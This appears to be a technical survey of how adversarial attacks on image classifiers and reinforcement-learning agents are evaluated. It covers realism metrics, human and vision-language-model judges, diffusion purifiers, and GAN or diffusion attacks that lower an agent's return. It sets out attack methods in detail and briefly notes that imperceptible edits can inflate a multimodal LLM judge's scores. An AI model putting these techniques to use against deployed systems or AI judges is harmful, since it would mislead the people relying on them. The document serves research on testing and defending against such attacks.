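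An LPIPS value means little without a familiar change for comparison. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that its adversarial changes were about as large, by LPIPS and SSIM, as cropping two pixels and resizing the image.

An attack can also exploit the network that computes a score. Some attacks, including the diffusion attack by Wang, Duan and colleagues, include LPIPS in the loss they minimize. The search may then find changes that people notice but that barely raise LPIPS, just as it finds changes that mislead the classifier. A low LPIPS from such an attack is therefore weak evidence of realism, as is a high score from AdvGAN's discriminator, which its generator learned to fool.

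Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 paired measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, with their ratings of individual images. TOPIQ, another learned measure, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for the colour shift, 0.27 for DiffAttack and −0.06 for Bhattad and colleagues' attack. No measure worked well for all six attacks.

*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) tested 25 generative models and found that their loss on an altered image was a poor measure of realism, even though the models had learned what real images look like. The median correlation between the loss and people's ratings of unnaturalness was −0.09 for faces and −0.20 for scenes, where a useful score would be clearly positive. The change in loss from the original to the altered image did better, with medians of 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for scenes. Because this measure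 needs an original image, the loss is more useful for edited photographs than for images made from scratch.

### Labels from a second classifier

A tester can also use another classifier to check whether an image still shows the intended class, but the classifier may reject valid images. In Song and colleagues' transfer test, which used only digits that people had confirmed, an ordinary ResNet misclassified 7.3% of the images, and 26.2% when the attack had added noise. The results do not show how many invalid images the network would accept, because people had already removed them.

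Four other classifiers labelled about 99% of the original photographs correctly but only 27% to 36% of the ACA versions. The attack may transfer very well, or the objects may no longer be recognizable, and only people looking at the images can tell which.

A second classifier's agreement is weak evidence that an image kept its class if that classifier learned from the same data and makes the same mistakes. The evidence is weaker still if the attack optimized that classifier's output, as the label term in Song and colleagues' attack does with the auxiliary classifier.

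### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can answer the same questions as human raters. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o nearly the same instructions as they gave their participants. Rating a full set of 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a human study. GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs as real and caught roughly nine in ten images from four of the attacks. It did much worse on the two attacks with the smallest differences in human ratings, catching 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's. It can serve as a first screen to reject obvious failures, but it misses many subtle ones.

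Newer models are probably better at judging whether images look real. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 models on telling generated portraits from photographs. In June 2026, the best models matched adults in their twenties and thirties. The title's claim that models have overtaken them is based on models added in July. The models' confidence was less well calibrated than people's. Spotting a generated portrait is a different task from spotting an adversarial edit to a real photograph.

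Other comparisons suggest that models are weak at judging small flaws. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a model's scores had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.70 with human ratings, about as high as those between people. But the model scored images too high when they had visible defects such as unreadable text and glitches at the edges of objects. DiffAttack often damages text, so a model used as a judge could miss the flaws that matter here.

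People are still needed even when several models rate the images. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), the models on a jury agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.37 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The paper includes no human ratings and advises using the scores only to rank methods.

The order of the images can also affect a judge's answer. *VLIC* (2025) has the model compare each pair twice, once in each order, and adds the two scores. If the model simply favours whichever image comes first by 3 points, the scores are +3 and −3 and cancel out. This does not protect against deliberate manipulation. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports that imperceptible changes to an image can raise the quality score such a judge gives it.

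A tester can measure a judge's reliability by having people label a random sample of the same images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* did this for a judge that graded answers to questions about images. The judge agreed with blind human grading on 99.0% of 300 items, and in all three disagreements it rejected an answer that people accepted. That judge could compare each answer with the correct one, so a judge that must decide the class from the image alone would need its own test.

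### What a report should state

Readers need enough numbers to work out the confirmed success rate. Suppose an attack makes 2,000 attempts and fools the classifier 800 times. The tester draws 200 of those 800 images at random for labelling, and people confirm 150 as errors. The confirmed share is 75%, give or take 6 points. Multiplying it by 800/2,000 gives a confirmed success rate of 30% of attempts, with a range of roughly 28% to 32%. A report that gave only the 75% would make the attack look more than twice as effective as it is.

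The report should also state:

- the results for each class, as well as the average;
- the exact question, the viewing time, the permitted answers (including "none of these"), the number of people per image and the rule for settling disagreements;
- the same people's answers for real images and for images made without the attack, since Kollovieh and colleagues' 70% confirmation rate is informative only beside the 94% for ordinary generated images;
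- how many people took part, how many the tester excluded and why, and what they were paid;
- for a claim that the images look real, the margin of equivalence, chosen before the study began;
- for each automatic score, the network, the reference images, the number of images and whether the attack optimized that score;
- for a vision-language model used as a judge, its version, its instructions and its rate of agreement with people on a sample of the same images.

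## Testing a defended classifier

When an attack rarely succeeds against a defended classifier, the classifier may make few errors, or the defence may only make the remaining errors harder for that attack to find. Most defences are designed to resist small pixel changes and may not protect against generated images.

### Does robustness to pixel changes carry over?

In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (2020), Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis measured both kinds of robustness on the same networks. They trained five small convolutional networks for each of three tasks: classifying MNIST digits, female or male faces from CelebA, and photographs of bedrooms or churches from LSUN. For each task, they trained two of the five on images with visible Gaussian noise. This made those networks more robust to small pixel changes, and it took less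 computation than adversarial training with PGD.

For the latent tests, they trained a separate generative model for each class, so that a search starting from a female face should stay among female faces. If $l$ is the code of an image of class $y$ and $D_y$ the decoder for that class, the search looks for the smallest $\Delta l$ that makes the network misclassify

$$D_y\Big(\frac{l}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}} + \Delta l\Big).$$

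The division pulls the code towards a typical member of the class, which offsets the search's tendency to lengthen codes until they leave the region where the decoder works well. Buzhinsky and colleagues followed gradients and found visibly smaller changes than Zhao and colleagues, who sampled codes at random.

The table compares one ordinary network and one noise-trained network for each task, with $\epsilon = 0.5$. Both distances are the average $\ell_2$ size of the smallest change found, scaled by the number of dimensions.

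| Task | Training images | Accuracy | Pixel distance | Latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0892 | 0.330 |
| MNIST | Noisy | 99.1% | 0.1702 | 0.332 |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.097 |
| CelebA | Noisy | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.096 |
| LSUN | Ordinary | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.106 |
| LSUN | Noisy | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.098 |

On CelebA, noise training made the smallest harmful pixel change 3.5 times as large but barely changed the latent distance. On LSUN, the pixel distance grew more than fivefold while the latent distance fell by 8%. Across all the CelebA and LSUN networks, latent distance rose with ordinary accuracy but was not positively associated with pixel robustness. The two kinds of robustness correlated on MNIST, but there the search had to move so far that it reached codes the generators had not learned to decode.

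The networks were small, with about 300,000 parameters, and the study reports no human labels for the altered images. About half of the smallest CelebA changes at $\epsilon = 0.5$ contained visible flaws. On both photograph tasks, the altered images that noise-trained networks misclassified differed more from the originals, both in pixels and to the eye, which is a benefit of noise training that the latent distance does not capture.

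Larger networks with adversarial training gave more favourable results. In Kollovieh and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, they kept some accuracy against ScoreAG's edits, while an undefended network kept none. But greater robustness to norm-bounded attacks did not bring more protection against ScoreAG. Of four networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the two that did best against targeted PGD (71.4% and 71.8% accuracy) kept 41.5% and 38.9% against ScoreAG. The other two had 68.0% and 68.4% against PGD, and kept 45.3% and 47.7% against ScoreAG. Four networks are too few to establish a trade-off, but the one with the highest accuracy against PGD had the lowest against ScoreAG.

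### Errors that stay among realistic images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, offer an explanation for this gap. They assume that realistic images lie on a low-dimensional surface, the data manifold, and ask whether attacks move images off it. To measure this exactly, they built a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with known shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. For any altered image, they could search for the nearest image that the same process could have produced.

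After a PGD attack with a limit of 0.3, the nearest image on the manifold was almost always the original letter, so PGD had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. A gradient search over latent codes also found errors on the manifold, but these were much harder to find. Stutz and colleagues count an image found this way as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its original class is still the most probable one.

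They then trained five networks at each of several training set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images. With more training data, the test error and the latent attack's success rate both fell, while PGD's success rate barely changed. More data can thus protect a classifier against latent search but not PGD, which fits the association with accuracy that Buzhinsky and colleagues found.

Measuring accuracy is not enough to test a classifier's on-manifold robustness, even though Stutz and colleagues conclude that such robustness is essentially generalization, meaning accuracy on new images. Test error measures how often the classifier gets typical images wrong, while an attacker looks for the worst image near each one. The ordinary CelebA network in the table above had 97.5% accuracy, yet for 67% of faces it made an error within a latent distance of 0.1.

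### Why the attack must fit the defence

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to black or white before classification. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. PGD would almost never succeed, even if rounding had removed none of the classifier's errors. This is called gradient obfuscation.

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. One technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the defence as normal but replaces its gradient with that of a simpler function, often one that returns its input unchanged. If the defence is random, expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over $K$ runs:

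$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x;\omega_k)),\,y\big),$$

where $g$ is the defence and $\omega_k$ the random numbers in run $k$. AdvGAN's low success rates on defended models came from generators trained against undefended ones, so they do not meet this standard.

Randomness also affects how a tester should count successes. If a random defence misclassifies an altered image on 20% of runs, an attacker who can submit the image ten times will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that evaluating a random defence once underestimates this risk. Worst-case robustness is a stricter measure that counts an image as safe only if the defence labels it correctly on every one of several runs.

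### Training on generated images

On-manifold adversarial training keeps the min–max form of ordinary adversarial training but moves the attack into latent space:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\theta,\, D(z_n+\zeta),\, y_n\big),$$

where $z_n$ is the code of training image $n$ and $D$ the decoder for its class. On the typeface letters, where the true decoder was known, this improved accuracy substantially, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on handwritten characters, and on clothing images it disappeared because the learned decoders were too poor. Stutz and colleagues recovered the gain there by training on the worst shifts, shears, scalings and rotations, which need no generator.

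The method assumes that an attacker's images resemble those from the defender's generator, but an attacker can choose another generator or retrain one. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), for example, fine-tuned GANs to attack an ImageNet classifier and the certified MNIST classifier of Wong and Kolter. People often did not see the requested class in ScoreAG's successful synthetic images, so training on such images without checking them could also teach the classifier many wrong labels.

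Simply adding generated images to the training set is a different method. Some of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Kollovieh and colleagues tested were trained with extra images from generative models, but the attacks used in training were still norm-bounded.

Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2021, limits each training attack by its LPIPS distance from the original image instead of by a norm. The method assumes that an attacker starts from a real image and stays close to it by this measure. An image made from scratch has no original, so the limit does not apply to it. LPIPS also matched human ratings poorly for several of the attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested.

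The choice of attack also matters here. Kollovieh and colleagues tested an undefended CIFAR-10 network with two LPIPS-based attacks from Laidlaw and colleagues. The network kept 31.8% accuracy under PPGD and 0.04% under LPA, so a tester who used only PPGD would miss many errors. ScoreAG can also use LPIPS as guidance, which cut its LPIPS distance to about a seventh and still left the undefended network with 0% accuracy. It could therefore serve as an independent test of a perceptually trained classifier.

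### Defense-GAN: replacing the input with a generated image

Defense-GAN searches for the code whose decoded image is closest to the input and classifies that image instead:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2, \qquad \text{output } f(G(z^*)).$$

A GAN trained on clean digits should be unable to reproduce a faint adversarial pattern, so replacing an input with the closest generated image should remove the pattern. This assumes that the classifier labels generated images correctly, but latent search is designed to find the ones it mislabels. If an attacker submits such an image, $G(z)$, the closest generated image is $G(z)$ itself, and the classifier still mislabels it.

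Buzhinsky and colleagues describe a later attack that broke Defense-GAN by searching the latent space for a misclassified image while limiting its pixel distance from the original. The defence therefore failed even against small changes. It offers still less protection against the natural adversarial examples of Zhao and colleagues, which come straight from a generator. Recent evaluations focus on diffusion models instead.

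### Cleaning the input with a diffusion model

DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, adds noise to the input and then denoises it. With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, an adversarial change of 0.03 to a pixel shrinks to 0.028, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. The noise masks the change, and the diffusion model rebuilds a plausible image. More noise removes stronger attacks but also more of the detail that identifies the class.

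Estimates of DiffPure's robustness have depended heavily on the attack used to test it. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10. The top row comes from Kollovieh and colleagues and the others from Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Targeted PGD against the classifier alone | 88.3% |
| BPDA with EOT | 81.4% |
| PGD with EOT through the purifier | 51.3% |
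| Low-frequency attack on a version of DiffPure | 0.0% |

The first three attacks can change each pixel by at most 8/255. The low-frequency attack limits perceptual distance instead. It changes neighbouring pixels together, which makes the pattern harder to denoise.

BPDA does poorly against a diffusion purifier because it assumes the purifier returns roughly the same image it was given, when the purifier actually changes the image substantially. Exact gradients are hard to compute because they must pass through every denoising step. *DiffAttack* (2023), which shares its name with the image-editing attack described earlier, lists the obstacles as vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness.

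Researchers disagree about how well AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, tests robustness. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found it less successful than PGD with EOT, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several later studies in which AutoAttack overestimated robustness. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, blame faulty gradients. Earlier programs averaged over too few random runs, used slightly different time steps when computing gradients, or left out some of the paths by which the input affects the result. With these faults corrected, AutoAttack did far better than in previous tests, and worst-case robustness fell below 17.19%.

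Kassis and colleagues also question the theory behind purification. A purifier is supposed to return any input to the distribution of natural images, but the network that does this can make errors too. They prove that an attack with correct gradients works mainly by making the diffusion model generate an image that the classifier gets wrong. The attack changes only the input, not the model's weights. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored some robustness to norm-bounded attacks but failed against their low-frequency attack.

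Newer purifiers adjust the image by optimization instead of running a fixed denoising process. TARO, in its simplest form, moves the image towards the target

$$u = u_c + \gamma(u_f - u_c),$$

where $u_c$ is a denoised estimate from a high noise level, which removes more of the attack, and $u_f$ one from a low noise level, which keeps more detail. If a pixel is 0.60 in $u_c$ and 0.70 in $u_f$, then $\gamma = 1.5$ gives a target of 0.75.

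This version kept 88.3% accuracy under PGD with EOT, but that attack approximated the purifier's gradient in one step. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full purification process on 128 images, accuracy was 71.1%. Adding a model of adversarial perturbations raised it to 87.5%, and this combined version kept 90.1% against the low-frequency attack. But the perturbation model must be trained on attacks generated in advance, and the low-frequency test used only 64 images in each of three trials. The inventors also ran these tests themselves, and earlier purifiers looked strong until other researchers attacked them.

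An attacker may not need access to the purifier. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made adversarial images against one diffusion purifier and tested them on eight other defences, which used filtering, compression or diffusion and did not include TARO. The average success rate was 80.4%, with changes of at most 4/255. All the systems used the same classifier, which a real attacker might not know. Wang and colleagues argue that a shared classifier does not guarantee success, since images made against weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones.

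Most of this evidence concerns alterations to existing images that are small by some measure. Kollovieh and colleagues tested ScoreAG's unrestricted edits on DiffPure, which classified 88.6% of them correctly, but they had made the edits against the classifier alone. A proper test would run the generator, purifier and classifier as one system. Latent search suits this test well because it can work from predicted labels, although a randomized purifier would require repeated queries for each latent code.

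Such tests take a lot of compute. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a PGD attack on a diffusion purifier that occupied two A100 GPUs for two days. The attack started from 64 correctly classified images and gave a worst-case robustness of 14.1%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. *NADD* (2026) uses a fixed subset of 512 images to limit compute. It also rejects tests that hide the purifier's gradients from the attacker, because a white-box attacker would have them.

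### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which the attacker could submit any image. The classifier had to distinguish birds from bicycles and could abstain when unsure. To prevent it from abstaining on everything, the rules required it to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly.

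Attackers would receive the defence's code and parameters. To break it, they would need one image that every human judge called a clear bird but the classifier labelled a bicycle, or the reverse. Requiring every judge to agree is stricter than a majority vote. In the earlier example, where each of five people has a 60% chance of reading an unclear image as a 1, all five would do so only 8% of the time.

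A defence that survived for 90 days would win half of the prize pool, and attackers would share the rest. One confirmed error was enough to lose, so a defence with 99.9% accuracy under attack could rank first on an ordinary leaderboard and still fail here. The rules also required defences to process at least one image per minute on a single GPU, which would exclude the slowest purifiers.

Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two on pixels and one that shifted and rotated images. The prize contest would open only after researchers had conclusively beaten these attacks. The 2018 paper proposes the contest but reports no results from it, so it provides no evidence that any classifier can meet the standard.

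Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks test a classifier on kinds of change its designers did not train against. Kollovieh and colleagues note that RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, has added a test that does not depend on a norm. Fixed benchmarks make comparisons easy, but Brown and colleagues expected defences to overfit even their own warm-up attacks. Once a benchmark is public, its attacks are no longer unforeseen, and a fixed set of images cannot be tailored to a new purifier.

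### Who would need such an attack?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers would have to limit themselves to small, unnoticeable changes. Attackers often have an easier method, such as covering a stop sign so that a car misses it, or trying ordinary images until one gets past a filter. The same objection applies to generated images, which may take over a minute each to produce.

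Brown and colleagues, whose co-author Goodfellow also worked on Gilmer's paper, answer that confident errors matter even without an attacker. A self-driving car that classifies the road as empty with high confidence may hit a pedestrian, whatever caused the error. This is a good reason to search for errors, but without an attacker the risk depends on how often such images occur in use. A tester should therefore measure that frequency, which an optimized search does not estimate.

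Some attackers do have a reason to alter images carefully. Kassis and colleagues give the examples of spam, phishing and child-abuse material, where a sender can keep resubmitting versions until one passes the filter. The image must keep its content to be useful, but it need not look unedited. A test of these filters should therefore check that the altered image still belongs to its original class, and can ignore whether people notice the change. Someone passing off a synthetic photograph as real needs the image both to keep its content and to look unedited.

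Researchers also disagree about how much access to give the attacker. Kollovieh and colleagues consider attacks made without access to the purifier more relevant to real-world problems. The 2026 transfer results weaken the case for testing only those attacks, because an attacker can prepare images against a public purifier and use them on a private one.

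## Finding which assumptions fail when an agent acts over time

The tests so far score a classifier on one image at a time, but an agent keeps acting, so one wrong action can change everything it observes afterwards. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) present SHIFT, an attack that uses a diffusion model, in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. They claim that GAN attacks on classifiers "do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning". The claim holds for AdvGAN and similar attacks as published, because their objectives rely on assumptions that fail for agents. It is much weaker for GANs in general, since other researchers have changed the objectives and trained attack generators against agents.

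Xiao and colleagues state some of these assumptions when they define AdvGAN's task. They start from pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where the images $x_i$ all come from the same unknown distribution and $y_i$ is the true class of $x_i$. Zhao and colleagues don't need labels, but they also assume a single distribution that both the original and altered images should come from.

| Assumption | Its use in attacks on classifiers | Why it fails for an agent |
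|---|---|---|
| Each image has one correct label | Defines an error | Several actions may be equally good |
| The harm is complete at one output | Lets every error count the same | The cost depends on the moment and may come later |
| Images are independent | Lets the tester count errors one by one | Each action affects the images that follow |
| The data distribution is fixed | Lets the generator train on typical images | The attack changes which images the agent meets |
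| One image is enough to judge plausibility | Lets a discriminator or a person check images separately | Plausible images can form an impossible sequence |
| The true class stays the same | Separates a model's error from a changed image | The attack may have to change the content that should decide the action |

### Images without a correct label

An agent learns from rewards, so its training images aren't labeled with correct actions. Often there is no single correct action. When the ball in Pong is moving away, moving the paddle up or down may give the same expected return. Steering at 2.1 degrees instead of 2.0 is also rarely a mistake, even though the output is different.

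A tester can use the agent's action on the unaltered image as a substitute label and count how often the attack changes it. This deviation rate is a poor guide to harm. Sun and colleagues measured it on a defended agent in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. PGD changed 3.2% of the agent's actions, while PA-AD, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the direction of its pixel changes, changed 10.3%. The average return was 29.0 under both attacks.

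An observer can notice an attack from an agent's odd behaviour as well as from odd images. This is presumably why *PGN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), which trains a generative network to attack agents, proposes an "action consistency ratio" as a measure of stealth.

### Nine errors can do less damage than one

Suppose a self-driving car makes ten decisions on a short trip. At nine of them, a wrong action, such as a late gear change, has a penalty of 1. At the tenth, a pedestrian is on a crossing, and failing to brake has a penalty of 100.

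| Steps at which the attack causes an error | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The nine ordinary steps | 90% | 9 |
| The crossing only | 10% | 100 |
| All ten steps | 100% | 109 |

By success rate, the attack on the nine ordinary steps is nine times as strong as the attack on the crossing, but it does less than a tenth as much damage. AdvGAN's fooling loss doesn't reflect this difference either, because it averages over images. It gives the crossing a tenth of the weight, although the crossing accounts for 92% of the possible damage. A generator could therefore reach a 90% success rate without fooling the agent at any crossing.

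The attacker can correct this by weighting each image by how much the right action's value exceeds the wrong one's. An attacker who can alter only a few frames can choose them using similar values, as SHIFT does. Timing matters much less to an attacker who can alter every frame, because an attack that works at all ten steps also works at the crossing.

Some errors are penalized only later. Suppose the car takes the wrong lane at step 4, and this makes a crash with a penalty of 100 unavoidable at step 10. A loss based on the immediate reward assigns no penalty to the lane change. With a discount factor of 0.99, the crash penalty discounted to step 4 is $0.99^6 \times 100 \approx 94$. To find such errors, the attack needs an estimate of the return.

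### Each action changes what comes next

A state perturbation attack replaces the true state $s_t$ with a false observation $\tilde{o}_t$ and leaves the environment alone. But the agent chooses its action from the false observation, and the action helps determine the next true state:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P\big(\,\cdot \mid s_t,\ \pi(\tilde{o}_t)\big).$$

If an attack turns a car two degrees off course and nothing corrects it, the car drifts about 1.7 metres sideways over the next 50 metres. The camera now shows the kerb up close. The agent may steer back, so the error does little harm, or it may fail completely because it rarely saw such views in training. A test on recorded video can't show either outcome because the recording continues along the original path.

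The drift also makes a generator trained on ordinary driving less effective. Suppose its attack works on 90% of images from the middle of the lane and 20% of images from near the kerb. If 1% of the training images come from near the kerb, the measured success rate is 89%. Once the attack has pushed the car aside and half of the car's images come from near the kerb, the rate falls to 55%. The generator therefore has to train on the states that its own attack causes, and those states change as the generator improves.

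Feedback also affects the statistics, because frames from the same episode share a history. Twenty episodes of 500 frames are therefore not 10,000 independent trials. For a measured rate of 50%, the margin of error would be about 1 percentage point with 10,000 independent trials and about 22 points with 20. When all the frames in an episode tend to succeed or fail together, the true margin is closer to 22 points, so testers should calculate uncertainty from whole episodes.

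Defences made for classifiers can also work poorly for agents. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) reports that, in most environments, simply adding adversarial states to the stored experience from which an agent learns either made training unstable and the agent worse, or gave little extra robustness against strong attacks.

### Plausible images in an impossible sequence

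Suppose each altered frame has a 0.99 chance of going unnoticed, independently of the others. The chance that 200 altered frames all go unnoticed is then $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. Raising that to 0.95 would require a chance of about 0.9997 per frame. If the attacker altered only ten frames around the crossing, the chance that all ten go unnoticed would be about 0.90, even at 0.99 per frame, so choosing the right moment helps the attacker avoid detection as well as do damage.

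Real frames are not independent. If all 200 frames share one flaw that an observer notices either at once or never, the chance that the attack goes unnoticed stays at 0.99. But comparing frames can expose an attack that no single frame reveals. If a pedestrian is visible in one frame, missing from the next and back in the third, each frame may look genuine even though the sequence is impossible.

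AdvGAN's discriminator cannot penalize this because it scores each image separately. FID does not detect it either, since shuffling a video's frames leaves its FID unchanged. The three human studies of realism and class described earlier also used still images. To judge an attack on an agent, people or a detector need to examine whole clips at the speed and length a real observer would see.

### Changing the content that should decide the action

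An attack on a classifier tries to preserve the true class, but an attack on an agent can remove a pedestrian from the observation, as in one of Sun and colleagues' examples. The agent sees an empty road and drives on, as would a person who saw only that image.

The agent and the person agree about what the altered image shows, so it is not an adversarial example by the usual definition. The action is wrong only in relation to the true scene. If a tester asks people what the altered image shows, they will say the road is empty, and the attack will count as a failure. The tester should instead compare the agent's action with the best action in the true state, and ask people separately whether the false observation is believable.

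The two kinds of attack also call for different defences. Better image recognition would help an agent that overlooks a visible pedestrian, but an agent whose camera image no longer contains the pedestrian would instead need another sensor or a memory of the pedestrian from earlier frames.

Sun and colleagues argue that norm-bounded attacks fail against the best defences because such attacks barely alter the meaning of an image. Some of those defences use a diffusion model to recover the true state, and the model easily removes faint noise. Whether an attacker has to change the image's content depends on the defence, since small pixel changes are enough to ruin the performance of many undefended agents.

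### Is the fault in GANs or in their objectives?

Sun and colleagues make their claim about GANs in a related-work appendix, where they blame "the absence of sequential structure, policy conditioning, or temporal consistency in GANs". AdvGAN and Zhao and colleagues' search, as published, do lack all three. AdvGAN's loss treats each image separately and doesn't include return. Zhao and colleagues look for the nearest latent code that changes one prediction, but that prediction may be unimportant.

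None of these gaps follows from using a generator and a discriminator. A generator can take extra inputs, such as the class label in Song and colleagues' GAN, and recent observations are another possible input. Let $h_t$ be the last few observations before time $t$, and let $\tilde{o}_t = G(s_t, h_t)$ be the false observation. An attacker could then train with the objective

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(h_t, s_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(h_t, \tilde{o}_t)\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s_t, \pi(\tilde{o}_t))\big],$$

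where the sequences in the first term come from play without an attack. The discriminator now scores a short sequence, so a pedestrian who vanishes between frames would count against the generator. The last term pushes the agent towards actions with a low return. It uses the true state $s_t$, because that is where the action takes effect. If the attack will continue, $Q^\pi$ should be replaced by the expected return under attack, which the attacker has to learn. For an agent that chooses among separate actions, averaging $Q^\pi$ over the policy's action probabilities keeps the gradient usable.

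Policy conditioning is the easiest of the three to add. AdvGAN already passes gradients from a fixed target model back to its generator, and the target can be a policy network instead of a classifier.

An ordinary image diffusion model lacks the same three properties. Sun and colleagues had to train theirs on histories of states and actions, then guide it with the agent's action values. They rightly acknowledge that "GANs or other generative methods" would need substantial changes to serve these goals, but ordinary diffusion models need substantial changes too.

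SHIFT has a practical advantage over AdvGAN because the same diffusion model can attack different policies in one environment without retraining, whereas an AdvGAN generator is trained to fool one particular target. A latent search also has this advantage. An attacker could train a history-conditioned GAN once on ordinary play, then search its latent codes for an observation that misleads whichever policy is under test.

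The appendix contains no experiment to support the claim. Sun and colleagues compared SHIFT with PGD, MinBest (which lowers the agent's preference for its best action), two versions of PA-AD, and simple rotations and shifts of the image. They did not test a GAN, and they describe adapting one as a separate line of research that is not directly comparable.

The appendix to the SHIFT paper also misdescribes some earlier work. It describes Zhao and colleagues' method as using a VAE-GAN, which would combine a GAN with a variational autoencoder, but they trained a Wasserstein GAN and a separate inverter. It also lists a paper by Baluja and Fischer among the GAN attacks, apparently the one on adversarial transformation networks, which had no discriminator. These mistakes do not affect SHIFT's results, but they are a reason not to treat the appendix as a careful comparison of methods.

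### Generators trained for long-term effects

Baluja and Fischer's network had in fact already been adapted to agents. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, placed such a network in front of a fixed Pong agent, so that it altered every input before the agent received it. They then trained the attack network and the agent together as if they were a single new agent, updating only the attack network's parameters. If $g$ is the attack network and $r^A$ the attacker's reward, the loss is

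$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r^A_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q'(s_{t+1}, a) - Q(s_t + g(s_t), a_t)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $Q'$ is a periodically updated copy of the combined network. This is the ordinary loss for learning action values, with the attacker's reward in place of the original one. It takes later rewards into account, so the attack can sacrifice something now for a larger gain later.

The attacker's reward was 1 whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line. Without an attack, eight agents trained to win at Pong hit this target about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they hit it about as often as agents trained from scratch to do so. Tretschk and colleagues limited the $\ell_2$ size of each change to about 2.8. Spread evenly over the four 84 × 84 frames in each input, this is about 0.017 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes were visible, but the researchers thought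 they would not have bothered a human player. With larger limits, the results varied more, possibly because training became unstable.

The attacker needed the agent's gradients and the same game environment to train the attack network, and would have to retrain it after any update to the agent. The attack is also inconsistent over time. Each screen stays in the agent's input for four steps, and the attack network alters the whole input again at each step, so the same screen can appear with four different perturbations. An attacker who can alter only the newest camera image could not change the earlier images again.

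The baseline that Tretschk and colleagues used is a second piece of counter-evidence. A separately trained policy chose the action that would best serve the attacker, and FGSM altered the screen to make the agent take it. On the five agents they had trained themselves, FGSM produced the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time, and the baseline collected about as much reward as their own attack, which used a trained network. On three OpenAI agents that had been trained for longer, FGSM produced the chosen action 49% to 61% of the time, and the trained network did better than the baseline. An attack made for classifiers can therefore serve a long-term goal without modification if a separate policy chooses the actions.

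The 2020 survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that divides the work between a generative model, which predicts future states, and a planner, which finds actions that lure the agent to a chosen state. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead trains one network to minimize the agent's expected return. It also describes training a copy of the policy from queries when the agent's parameters are secret, much as AdvGAN uses distillation to copy a classifier.

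### A GAN that lowers an agent's return

The most direct counterexample uses a generator and a discriminator. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, attack agents that control simulated robots from camera images. A third network, the shadow critic $Q_{\text{shadow}}$, estimates the return that the agent will collect while under attack. For an altered image $s'$ and the action $a$ that the agent takes on seeing it, the generator lowers

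$$-\log D(s') + \lambda\, Q_{\text{shadow}}(s', a).$$

The first term rewards images that the discriminator classifies as real, and the second rewards a low return. The attacker has no access to the agent's internals, so it cannot pass a gradient through the agent's choice of action. The critic therefore has to learn from experience which altered images are associated with low returns.

Training the generator and critic at the same time was unstable, so Huang and colleagues alternate between them. They also train a world model, a network that predicts the next image and reward, and use it to simulate some of the experience. This reduced the number of steps in the real environment from 800,000 to 160,000. After training, the generator doesn't need to query the agent.

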